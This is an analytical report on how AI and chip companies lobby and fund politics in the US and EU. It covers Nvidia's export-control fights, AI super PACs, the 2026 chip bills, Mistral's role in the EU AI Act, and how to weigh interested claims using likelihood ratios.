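The biggest gap in lobbying disclosure may be executives' own access. The law generally requires companies to name an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of that person's work, and a chief executive rarely spends that much time on it. Jensen Huang traveled with President Trump to the Middle East and Britain and gave money for the new White House ballroom, according to the Revolving Door Project. He also sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, as do Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Marc Andreessen, Issue One notes. Companies don't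 have to include any of this in their lobbying reports, though it may influence policy more than any of the meetings they do have to report.

### Trade associations

A company can also lobby through an association, which then appears in the records as the lobbyist. *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (CBS News, December 2026) reported on a nearly $10.5 million effort to persuade federal lawmakers to keep allowing the industry to sell technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. CBS's sources said he spoke with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day.

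The $10.5 million cannot be one year of spending by the SIA, which spent $1.82 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project. Adding Nvidia's own lobbying brings that year's total to only $6.8 million. The $10.5 million must therefore cover several years, several payers or both, and it should not be added to Nvidia's total in the table.

Teter's role is the more useful finding. Nvidia's published policy requires its general counsel to approve its lobbying and trade association memberships, so his involvement is no surprise. But an official who hears the same request from Nvidia and then from the SIA may think that a whole industry reached it independently. The SIA's other members include companies that also want to sell to China, so its position could reflect a real consensus. A researcher could test this by identifying members that would lose from the policy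 and checking whether they objected.

Nvidia also belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, which spent $2.88 million on lobbying in 2025, and to TechNet, which works in all 50 states and spent $1.97 million on lobbying at the federal level. Anthropic did not directly sign the Council's 2026 letter on open models.

### Super PACs

Two networks of super PACs spent most of the AI industry's election money in 2026. Super PACs cannot legally give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

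Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and one national set of AI rules. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the group has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Brockman gave as an individual, so the money is not quite OpenAI's, but he and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, both have a stake in the company's success. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

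Public First, a rival network that began months later, wants stricter rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections.

Outsiders cannot fully check that condition. Public First Action is a "social welfare" nonprofit, so it does not have to name its donors. It has given about $24 million to its three super PACs, which must disclose that the nonprofit paid them but not who paid the nonprofit. Even if Public First Action keeps Anthropic's money separate, using that money for other costs lets it spend more of its remaining funds on elections. Leading the Future is more open about its funding because it is a super PAC and must list its donors.

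Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Many did not mention AI at all, and so made no argument about an AI race with China. Leading the Future gave $20 million each to Think Big, which appeals to Democrats, and American Mission, which appeals to Republicans. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also backed candidates of both parties with ads suited to each party's voters.

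The networks probably left AI out of the ads because so many voters distrust it. The ads therefore contain almost no evidence for judging the industry's arguments. The industry makes its case about China to officials, and a voter who sees one of these ads learns neither that case nor who is behind the ad. To find out, the voter would have to follow a trail of filings. The ad names a super PAC such as American Mission, the super PAC's Federal Election Commission filings name Leading the Future, and Leading the Future's filings name the Brockmans.

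Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote his state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Stan's totals differ slightly from Sledge's.

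Bores lost even though the side backing him spent nearly twice as much. But Leading the Future did not clearly get what it wanted, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest of these efforts, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, Stan reports. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, although the Republicans it backed had also done badly.

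Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A network that publishes its win rate can raise it by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Such spending may still buy goodwill from the winners.

### Officials with a financial stake

Sometimes the person arguing for a policy also decides it. A federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the ban if it considers their financial interest too small to influence their work.

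David Sacks, who argued from the White House for wider chip sales, is a partner in a venture capital firm. In 2025 the White House gave him two ethics waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, after he had sold or begun to sell many of his holdings. That November, The New York Times reported that he still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied misusing his position.

A waiver describes the interests an official has kept and explains why the government's lawyers thought them minor. It doesn't prove that the official is impartial or corrupt. The number of AI companies in which the official has an interest doesn't settle the matter either, because many start-ups now describe themselves as AI companies, and a policy can affect them differently. A start-up that rents computing power, for example, might benefit if Nvidia sold fewer chips abroad. A critic who thinks Sacks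 profited from chip exports would need to name a holding and show how the export decision changed its value.

### Think tanks and advocacy groups

American think tanks do not generally have to disclose their donors, though many do. A donor list shows that a company paid the institution, but rarely whether the money supported a particular paper. The next step is to check whether the think tank ever disagrees with its donors, as Brookings did over the GAIN AI Act.

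Much of the funding for groups worried about advanced AI comes from philanthropy. The largest source is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported the Center for AI Safety and CNAS, the think tank that wanted to keep limits on chip sales to Gulf states. Coefficient Giving's lobbying arm, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, filed two reports of $110,000 each in the second quarter of 2026, according to Legis1. Neither report specified a subject. Nvidia spent more than five times as much that quarter.

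These donors don't sell chips, but they are not neutral. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so some of the philanthropic money and some of the commercial money come from people with a stake in the same company. Conviction can also bias people. A foundation that believes advanced AI could be catastrophic will tend to support researchers who agree, and those researchers may never have to answer to a funder who doubts it.

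Nvidia has made a cruder version of this point by calling the AI Diffusion Rule "doomer science fiction". A doomer is someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. The label fits some supporters of export controls, but not Microsoft or senators such as Jim Banks and Tom Cotton, who backed the GAIN AI Act for reasons unrelated to that fear. It is also not evidence that the controls fail, because whether smugglers were moving chips through Malaysia does not depend on anyone's beliefs about catastrophe.

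Companies also fund advocacy groups, whose names can be misleading. A California filing by OpenAI (2026) concerns the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose full legal name identifies OpenAI as a sponsor. California requires campaign committees to include their sponsors in their names, but most groups that publish reports or sign letters in Washington face no such rule.

### Tracing one advocate

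Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a good subject because he at first appears independent. In September 2025, he argued for the GAIN AI Act on the grounds that chips were in short supply.

1. **The employer.** Americans for Responsible Innovation is a social welfare nonprofit, like Public First Action. Its tax returns show its income but not its donors. Foundations often publish the grants they make, so a search from the donor's side can fill part of the gap.
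2. **Other positions.** Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped found Public First in late 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman.
3. **The money behind those positions.** Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, with $40 million.
4. **The donor's interest.** Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act and competes with the Chinese labs that would have bought the chips.
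5. **The dates.** Carson made his argument before Public First existed, so Anthropic's donations to it could not have paid for what he said.

Carson, an advocate of chip limits, leads a group with $40 million from Anthropic. The dates make it more likely that the company gave money to people who already agreed with it than that it bought his opinion. Checking the dates is the step people most often skip, and most readers who saw only a headline about the funding would infer that his opinion had been bought. The funding still matters for anything Carson has said since. If he and Anthropic now support the same bill, they should not count as two independent sources.

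His funding also doesn't weaken his claim about chip supply, because the evidence for or against a shortage is the same whoever pays him.

### Why a large budget is weak evidence

Companies often spend most on lobbying when they are in trouble, so a growing budget does not necessarily mean growing influence. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million a year later, while it was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It spent even more the next quarter, but in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline while it negotiated.

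Lobbyists' own success rates are also a poor guide to their influence. The Revolving Door Project quotes TechNet's claim that its position prevailed on 87% of the 808 state bills it worked on in 2025. Most state bills fail regardless of lobbying, so an association that mainly opposes bills would prevail most of the time even if it had no influence.

Small sums can matter, too. If CBS's sources are right about Teter, his daily calls to senior officials cost almost nothing and may have achieved more than the SIA's paid lobbyists did. A super PAC can also influence politicians it never spends against, if they saw what happened to Bores and decided to avoid AI legislation. Election results and spending reports cannot show this kind of influence, which would be visible, if at all, in bills that lawmakers weakened or never introduced.

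## Judging whether lobbying changed a decision

A company can lobby for a decision and get it without having influenced it. The official may have wanted the same thing already, or may have been reacting to something else. Showing influence requires arguing that the decision would have been different without the lobbying. Nobody can observe that directly, so the argument has to rest on the order of events, comparisons between similar decisions, and details that only one explanation accounts for.

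### What research on lobbying has found

The best-known American study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They found 98 issues that came before the federal government between 1999 and 2002 by asking a sample of lobbyists what they had been working on. For each issue they identified the opposing sides, measured their resources and allies, and followed the policy for up to four years.

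On about 60% of the issues, policy had not changed by the end. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. Allies in government were a better predictor, since the side with more high-level officials behind it won nearly four times in five.

Baumgartner and his colleagues don't conclude that money is useless. Rich companies often oppose each other, as Nvidia and Microsoft did over the GAIN AI Act, so their spending may partly cancel out. Existing policy also reflects what powerful groups won in the past, so an industry that only defends the current rules may be benefiting from influence it used years earlier.

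The president can change chip export rules without Congress, which isn't true of the policies at stake in most of the 98 issues. A chipmaker that wants looser controls may therefore need to persuade only one office.

The 98 issues also include only subjects that someone was already lobbying about, and a company may have more influence over which subjects come up at all. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), which examines how the industry might bend American regulation toward its own interests. Fifteen of the experts described agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials work on and how they understand them. Thirteen described direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten the industry's influence on academic research, and nine its management of information. Seven cited officials' deference to high-status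 people in the industry, and seven cited the media.

These figures count the experts who described a channel, so they don't measure how well any channel works. They are still a good reason to look for influence before a bill exists. If AI companies helped convince officials that AI policy is mainly a contest with China, that could matter more than anything the companies did about a particular bill, and a study of individual bills would miss it.

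### Comparing explanations

The first step is to establish when the official first took the position, when the company first made contact, and when the wording changed. If the official held the position before that contact, the company's lobbying didn't create it, though it may have helped the official keep it or act on it.

The next is to list the other explanations and work out what each one predicts that the others don't.

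| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Lobbying | Officials change position after contact with the company, and the decision contains details that mainly the company wanted |
| The president's own aims | He wanted the result before the company approached him, and he treats companies that did not lobby the same way |
| Trade talks | The decision comes with concessions from the other country, and may be undone if the talks fail |
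| Security advice | The decision follows new intelligence or technical findings, and its limits match what the chips can do |
| Public opinion | Polls move first, and politicians in close races move before those in safe seats |
| Scandal | People who had opposed or ignored a measure support it only after the news breaks |

Several of these can be true at once. A lobbyist may give a president an argument for something he already wanted to do, and a scandal may help one side's lobbyists more than the other's. Participants' accounts of their own reasons are of limited help, because officials prefer to cite the national interest, lobbyists want their clients to think the fee was worth it, and losing politicians would often rather blame a rich company than admit they lacked the votes.

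The most useful comparison is between two decisions where the lobbying was similar and the outcome was not.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had unusual access to President Trump in 2025, and Nvidia twice won permission to sell a restricted chip in China. The administration stopped exports of the H20 in April and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell chips in China if they gave the government 15% of the sales. The deal divided Congress, according to Fortune (2025). In December Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in China, this time for 25%, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025).

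The timing of Huang's meetings with Trump is some evidence that lobbying influenced the decisions. They met a few days before the July reversal. They met again on December 3 to discuss export controls, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls* (2025). The H200 decision came within a week of that meeting.

Access did not always work. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized Huang for attending a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago in early April 2025. Within days of that dinner, the administration told Nvidia that it would need licences for the H20. A critic who mentions the dinner and the July reversal but leaves out the licence requirement makes the access look more effective than it was.

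Trump's own aims explain the 15% or 25% charge on Nvidia's sales better than lobbying does. Nvidia had no reason to ask for the charge, so the idea almost certainly came from the government, and it fits Trump's taste for tariffs and for deals that bring in money. Trade talks are a good explanation for the decision to resume H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that resuming the sales was part of an agreement with China over rare-earth magnets. He had a reason to present the reversal as a trade rather than a favor, but China did resume magnet exports around that time.

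In the autumn of 2025 Trump said that he would discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its most advanced at the time, with China. Nellis reports that lawmakers from both parties urged him not to allow the sales, and that he left the restrictions in place. Nvidia had much the same access that autumn as it had in July and December, so access alone can't explain all three outcomes. Something else, perhaps security advice or the objections from Congress, kept Blackwell sales restricted.

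Nvidia's lobbying and Trump's preferences mostly favored the same policies, so their effects are hard to separate. The July reversal is the best evidence that lobbying had influence, because the administration gave up a position it had taken only three months earlier. But the trade talks were happening at the same time and could also explain the reversal.

### What the three 2026 bills would do

In 2026 Congress took up three bills that would limit the president's freedom to make such decisions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the versions negotiators had reached by early December.

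- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it covers Chinese companies that use such chips remotely in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
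- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Nvidia has the most to lose from the first two bills and ASML from the third, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

All three bills had made progress long before the scandal in November. By mid-July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of each with significant bipartisan support. Senators had also put them into the manager's amendment to the NDAA, a package of changes that the bill's leaders assemble before a floor vote. *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report that the senator's office republished on July 15, describes both steps. Banks and Warren were among the bills' main supporters. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs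 as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the Chinese government's objections on July 17.

The votes on the defense bill itself are weak evidence of lawmakers' views on chips. The House passed its version 216 to 212 that month, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the Senate version because of its cost and the war with Iran, although many of them wanted the chip bills.

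### The industry's letter and Anthropic's exit

Late that summer, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) sent a letter asking the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to strip all three bills from the NDAA. The trade association, whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets. It called the 18 months in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". Anthropic supported all three bills and quit the association over the letter, as Axios' *Scoop* reported.

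ITI said the letter reflected a "broad consensus" of its members. Anthropic's departure shows that at least one member disagreed strongly, but not what the others thought. An association can reach a consensus because most members agree, or because those with little at stake let the most affected members decide.

The letter is also hard to reconcile with Mike Flynn's testimony for ITI earlier in the year, when he asked for allied limits on chipmaking tools, which the MATCH Act is meant to bring about. ITI may have objected to the bill's deadline and its pressure on allies rather than its aim. A committee that received both requests would have been right to ask which part of the bill ITI opposed.

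The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's own representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview.

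Foster has a stake in the bill and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's later behavior supports his account. Faisal reports that on November 30 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. If Foster's account is accurate, a trade association told Congress that tracking chips might be impossible while Nvidia, its best-known member, believed otherwise. The argument does not seem to have persuaded Congress, since the tracking requirement stayed in the bill.

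Anthropic's influence should be judged by the same test as Nvidia's. Anthropic wanted the bills and, so far, is getting them. Its departure from ITI can't be the reason, because senators had already put the bills in their package in July. Its earlier lobbying may have helped, and it spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the first half of the year. But Banks, Warren and other sponsors were already pushing for chip limits in 2025, and conservative groups such as Heritage Action and American Compass also supported the bills, so the bills' progress can be explained without Anthropic's help.

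### The White House

The White House had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act but had not taken a public position on the 2026 bills by mid-July. Axios later reported that the bills had gone into the Senate package after "White House technical assistance".

Technical assistance usually means that officials comment on a bill's wording and warn of practical problems. Agencies do this even for bills they dislike, so it isn't an endorsement. It does suggest that the White House was negotiating over the text and not simply trying to block the bill, which is a change from the year before. At the end of September, Nvidia and AMD were still lobbying the administration to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026). The companies may have thought they could still persuade the White House.

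The administration did not publicly oppose the bills before Trump's meetings with Xi Jinping that autumn, even though Beijing had already objected to them. This counts against the explanation that trade talks controlled the administration's position, but a president may also find it useful to let Congress make threats he would rather not make himself.

### The November scandal

In early November, news organizations reported that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China get restricted chips, and American authorities also suspect Alice Huang of spying for China. Beijing denies the spying allegation, and Jensen Huang told senators that he didn't believe it either. He resigned as chief executive, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in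 doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

He had his job back by the end of the month. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called him twice while he was out, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

Lawmakers said almost immediately that the scandal would help the chip bills. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reported this on November 10 and noted that all three bills were already candidates for the NDAA. Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson described a "developing consensus" for limiting chip exports to China.

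On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the department has considered public comments. It restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The timing is consistent with that, but officials rarely write such a rule from scratch in a week or two. They may have had a draft ready and published it sooner than planned, which dated drafts would confirm or rule out.

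Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that Commerce also restricted seven Asian companies later in the month. Agencies sometimes act to persuade Congress that a new law is unnecessary. If Commerce was trying to do that, it had not succeeded by early December.

### What Huang now says about the bills

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Its chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, told him that the export bills belonged in the NDAA and that he hoped Huang would be "full throated" in supporting some of them, according to the partial transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

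In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) neither supports nor opposes the three bills, and he names none of them. He mentions "earnest policy debates" about China and open models, then writes that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully".

Senator Banks seems to have believed that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had moved further. Faisal reports that Banks complained about Nvidia's lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and added, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. The exchange suggests that Huang had said something favorable about the legislation, but a hostile question is poor evidence of what he said or which bill he meant. It is safest to say only that Huang had stopped opposing the bills in his formal testimony. Headlines saying he endorsed them would need a direct quotation.

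Huang's testimony accepts one of the GAIN AI Act's main aims. He writes that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. This doesn't contradict Nvidia's opposition to the Act, since a company may think both that Americans should come first and that they already do. But Huang would have found it harder to fight the 2025 bill after saying this.

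Huang also put more emphasis on the race. In December 2025, according to Reuters, he had played down the idea that one country might achieve AI supremacy. A year later he told the senators that "America must win the global AI competition", and that the country is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. The second claim is the usual argument from market share. Scott had addressed that argument in his opening remarks, saying that "the race is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

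Nvidia may lose little by deferring at the moment. It has stopped selling the H200 in China, though it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. A company under investigation has good reason not to risk its remaining goodwill by defending sales it isn't making. So the softer position is weak evidence that Huang now thinks the controls are wise.

Banks also said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill. The company spent about that much on all its federal lobbying in 2025. Warren went further at the hearing, saying that Huang had "lobbied hard to kill those provisions, and he won." Huang did lobby, but the bill had other obstacles, so its removal doesn't prove that his lobbying was the cause.

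### What moved Congress

Senators put the bills into the NDAA package almost four months before the scandal broke, so the scandal can't explain their decision. Two earlier events explain it better.

One reason for new legislation on chip exports was Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. On December 11, 2025, Warren told the Senate that it should "pass bipartisan legislation that reins in this administration", according to the Congressional Record on GovInfo. She named two bills that were ready, including one to stop the president from approving advanced chip sales to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act addresses the same complaint by letting Congress block licences. That provision makes much more sense as a response to a president whom Congress did not trust with the decision than as a response to smuggling, which happens without a licence.

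The other was growing evidence of smuggling. 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China* reports that in March 2026 Banks and Warren asked the Commerce Department to suspend some export licences after prosecutors charged three employees of the server company Super Micro, including a co-founder. In June Feith (2026) testified to the Banking Committee that smuggling and loopholes might have let vast quantities of advanced American AI technology reach China. He saw a "rare legislative opportunity" in the package of bills then before Congress. Smuggling explains why the Chip Security Act would require tracking. The bill dates from May 2025, so the 2026 cases can't have inspired it, but they may have won it more votes.

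The scandal could still have mattered at the last stage, because without it negotiators might have dropped the 2026 bills as they had dropped the GAIN AI Act. Scott's support is the clearest sign that something changed. His committee, Senate Banking, is responsible for export controls, and he first signaled support for the bills on the day of the hearing, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the deal needed. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* also found more Republicans signaling support in November.

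People who had not committed themselves did so after the news, as the scandal explanation predicts. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a time when an event makes officials want to act and they turn to proposals that advocates have already prepared. Some advocates saw the news as such an opening at the time. On November 23, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026).

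However, too much else had changed since 2025 for a clean comparison. A House committee had approved all three bills, while the GAIN AI Act never got through the House. The White House was helping to word the bills instead of campaigning against them. The scandal also broke in the same week as the midterms, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January, as the analyst Patience notes. So Republicans who wanted to write the new rules themselves had a reason to finish in December even without the scandal.

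The two events happened in the same week, so their dates can't separate them, but evidence of what the negotiators thought in October could. If Scott's staff were already working out terms then, the scandal probably affected only the announcement. If he had been blocking the bills and stopped in November, the scandal or the election must have had a larger effect. Public opinion is the weakest explanation. Voters distrust AI, but they have shown little interest in export licences, and few of the bills' leading supporters seem to have faced a close race over them.

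The bills had wide support before November, and the scandal probably made them harder to remove. Chip companies were losing on the main question but may have done better on the details. By July, the ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act had shrunk from two years to 18 months. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but negotiators changed this to a requirement for American permission.

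Both changes are the kind one would expect from lobbying, and a researcher who checked only whether the bills passed would miss them. But sponsors also soften bills to win votes, and the Dutch and Japanese governments had their own reasons to object to the servicing ban. Neither report that describes these changes identifies who asked for them. A researcher could look for that by comparing earlier drafts with the companies' written comments.

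As of December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the three bills in the NDAA, but both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Bloomberg expected the text within days. The GAIN AI Act was dropped at about this point a year earlier, so it is safer to check the published text before saying that the chip companies lost.

### Mistral and the EU AI Act

A European case raises the same problem with a smaller company and a more sympathetic government. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised and held shares in Mistral, a French AI company founded in the spring of 2023. In June 2023, during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, the European Parliament proposed binding duties for developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend. O helped organize an open letter in which more than 150 European executives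 warned that the draft would harm Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that November opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead, initially without penalties. Mistral had been arguing that the law should regulate the uses of AI and not the underlying technology, and the three governments made the same argument in their paper.

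There is a reasonable case that Mistral influenced France. In May 2022, while France held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, it circulated a text that put duties on general-purpose AI. Eighteen months later, when there was a promising French company in the field, France opposed such duties. The earlier text is an imperfect guide to France's own position at the time, because a country holding the presidency is supposed to seek compromises among all the member states.

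President Emmanuel Macron's own aims also explain much of the change. He had been promoting French AI since 2018, five years before Mistral existed, and a president who already wants a national champion needs little persuasion to listen to one. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha, which is consistent with governments protecting their own firms. Italy signed too, though it had no company of comparable prominence, and that fits a broader worry about competitiveness better than it fits lobbying by Mistral.

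The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, and kept binding rules. Developers of general-purpose models had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law initially identified by the amount of computing used in training, also had to assess and reduce serious risks. Open-source models below that level were exempt from some of the duties. Macron criticized the deal within days, and France accepted it in February 2024.

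Mistral therefore lost the main argument but benefited from some details of the rules, because it published open models and was smaller than its American rivals. Other open-source developers had also asked for the open-source exemption, so Mistral can't take sole credit for it. Weeks after France gave in, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. Several members of the European Parliament felt misled, because France had defended the company as a European alternative to American technology. The partnership shows that the sovereignty argument was weaker than it had sounded, but it isn't evidence of how much influence Mistral had in November.

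### Grading the evidence

In the table, evidence is strong if a document or a participant with no reason to exaggerate connects the lobbying to the change. It is moderate if officials moved after the lobbying and at least one detail fits lobbying better than other explanations. It is weak if it shows only that the company had access and got what it wanted. None of the cases has strong evidence.

| Case | Outcome | Main rival explanation | Evidence that lobbying changed it |
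|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and the H20, July 2025 | Administration reversed its ban | Trade talks with China | Moderate |
| Nvidia and the H200, December 2025 | Sales allowed, with a 25% charge | The president's own aims | Weak to moderate |
| Companies against the AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Administration dropped the rule | A new president and complaints from foreign governments | Weak |
| Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Negotiators left it out of the NDAA | White House opposition; no House bill | Weak to moderate |
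| Chip companies against the three bills, 2026 | Leaders agreed to attach them to the NDAA | Not applicable, since the companies were losing | None on the main question |
| Chip companies and the bills' details, 2026 | Shorter ban and softer servicing rules | Compromise for votes; allied governments | Weak |
| Anthropic for the three bills, 2026 | Same deal, which Anthropic wanted | H200 backlash, smuggling, then the scandal | Weak |
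| Mistral and the French government, 2023 | France opposed binding rules for foundation models | Macron's industrial policy | Moderate |
| Mistral and the final EU AI Act, 2023 | Binding rules stayed, with some exemptions | Compromise; other open-source developers | Weak |

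## Deciding how far to discount an interested claim

Nvidia's denial in 2025 that American customers were short of chips was weak evidence about whether there was a shortage, because Nvidia would probably have said the same thing in either case. A reader would be wrong to believe the denial just because Nvidia knows its own order book better than anyone, or to conclude that there must be a shortage because Nvidia would gain from denying one.

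Discounting a claim is different from rejecting it. A reader who fully discounts Nvidia's denial returns to their earlier view and looks for better evidence. Treating Nvidia's motive as a refutation instead leads the reader to believe the opposite of the denial, and so to side with Nvidia's rivals without evidence that they are right.

The discount also applies only to claims that rest on the speaker's word. Once an engineer has tested Anthropic's claim about how well the H20 chip generates text, what Anthropic had to gain no longer matters.

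### Likelihood ratios

The size of the discount depends on how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true, compared with if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The probabilities below are made-up examples.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a proposed export rule would badly damage American chipmakers. A chipmaker then says that it would. The reader estimates a 95% chance that the company would say this if it were true and a 90% chance if it were false. In 1,000 such disputes, the claim would be true in 400, and the company would make it in 380 of those. The claim would be false in the other 600, and the company would still make it in 540. The company would therefore be right in 380 of the 920 disputes in which it made the claim, or 41%, so hearing the claim should raise the reader's belief by about one percentage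 point.

Working in odds gives the same answer faster. A 40% chance is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and multiplying the two gives new odds of 0.70. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability, which is 0.70 ÷ 1.70, or 41%.

In this example, the reader would learn more from the company's silence than from its speech. The company stays quiet in 20 of the 400 true cases and 60 of the 600 false ones, so its silence should lower the reader's belief in the claim from 40% to 25%. If a filing leaves out a claim that the company would want to make, the reason is worth finding out, although it may be innocent.

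A statement against interest is much stronger evidence. Suppose the reader again starts at 40%, this time on the claim that smugglers are moving large numbers of a company's chips to China. Suppose also that the company would admit this with probability 50% if it were true and 2% if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25. In 1,000 such cases, the company would make 200 true admissions and 12 false ones, so an admission raises the reader's belief to 94%.

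| Belief before the statement | After a ratio of 1.06 | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 74% |
| 40% | 41% | 57% | 94% |
| 70% | 71% | 82% | 98% |

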